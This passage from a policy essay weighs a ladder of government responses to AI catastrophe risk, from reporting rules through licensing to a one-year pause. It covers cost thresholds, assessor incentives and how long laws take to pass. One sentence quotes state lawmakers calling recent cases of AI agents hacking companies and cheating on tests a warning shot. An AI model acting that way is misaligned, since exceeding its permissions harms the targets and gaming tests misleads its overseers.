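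Companies would press assessors for low numbers, and campaigners might press for high ones. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. The project acknowledges these dangers and considers compute quotas harder to abuse. It also points out that existing outside assessments, such as METR's, don't put a number on the risk.

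If responses escalate in a few large steps, it is more tempting to understate the risk. When a company must halt at an estimated risk of 1.1 percent but can continue without restriction at 0.9 percent, a small change in the estimate could be worth billions of dollars to it. The company would gain less from a small change if it instead paid a charge that rose steadily with the estimated risk.

### Rules for stepping down

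The colour-coded alert's failure suggests that a costly step should lapse unless officials renew it and publish their reasons. But a pause could then expire too early, so the law might let officials renew it quickly while requiring more evidence each time.

When officials decide whether to step down a response, they also have to estimate what the risk would be if they did so now. Suppose the risk is 3 percent without a pause and 1.5 percent with one, and the trigger for a pause is 1.9 percent. If officials lift the pause because 1.5 is below 1.9, the risk goes back to 3 percent and they have to impose the pause again.

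A pause can also stop being worthwhile even if the danger hasn't changed. Suppose $1 trillion of the earlier pause's $6 trillion cost comes from halting work at the start, so a second year costs $5 trillion. If the second year removed as much risk as the first, a 1.6 percent probability of catastrophe would justify continuing. If it removed half as much, the probability would have to be at least 3.1 percent. In that case, a government that estimates the risk at 2.5 percent should start the pause but end it after a year.

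### How long a law takes

If AI advances as fast as in the AI Futures Project's example, a legislature that starts writing a law when AI reaches the trigger may finish after the most dangerous period is over. In that example, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. California took nearly two years from its first frontier AI bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed, until SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

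In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), American lawmakers who sponsored three state AI safety laws called recent cases of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests "a warning shot".

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate programming, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some members would start now, partly because by the time everyone agreed that AI had reached this point, it might already have passed more dangerous ones.

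Legislators can avoid most of the delay by passing the whole ladder of responses in advance and leaving officials to apply it. They would also need to pay for people who can judge whether AI has reached a trigger. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, or $840 million over ten years. If being ready removed 0.1 percent of the risk, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify that spending would be 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000.

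### A ladder built from required probabilities

The government could introduce the four responses compared earlier one at a time as the estimated probability of catastrophe rises. If each response stays in force when the next is added, the government should add each one when the estimate reaches its incremental required probability. This example still uses invented costs and efficacies and assumes that the responses work independently.

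| Step | Added cost | Begins at a risk of | Chance that no catastrophe was coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | $100 million | 0.003% | 99.997% |
| Safety research | $100 billion | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Licensing | $1 trillion | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| One-year pause | $6 trillion | 1.9% | 98.1% |

The last column gives the rate of false alarms if the estimates are accurate and the government acts at the threshold. About 98 in 100 such pauses would prove unnecessary, but pausing would still be worth its cost on average. A government should explain this before it begins a pause, because voters who expected a catastrophe and saw none might think the assessors had been wrong.

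The ladder also has to specify a period, as the asteroid thresholds do. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimates that if AI progress is slow, the risk of catastrophe, broadly defined, is 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. The first figure would justify only reporting rules, while the second would justify every step, including the pause. A ladder based on the risk by 2100 might start at the top and have no steps left to add if the danger grew. A shorter period would leave room to respond to bad news, but each response's efficacy would have to be estimated over the same period.

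Sceptics might accept such a ladder more readily than an immediate pause. Someone whose estimate is 0.12 percent should think there is at most a 1 in 16 chance that her estimate will ever reach 1.9 percent. If the ladder followed her own estimate, the expected cost of including the pause would be at most about $380 billion instead of $6 trillion. But it would follow the official assessors' estimate, and if that started at 10 percent, the pause would begin on the first day. She would therefore want to know who the assessors were and what they currently believed before agreeing to any thresholds.
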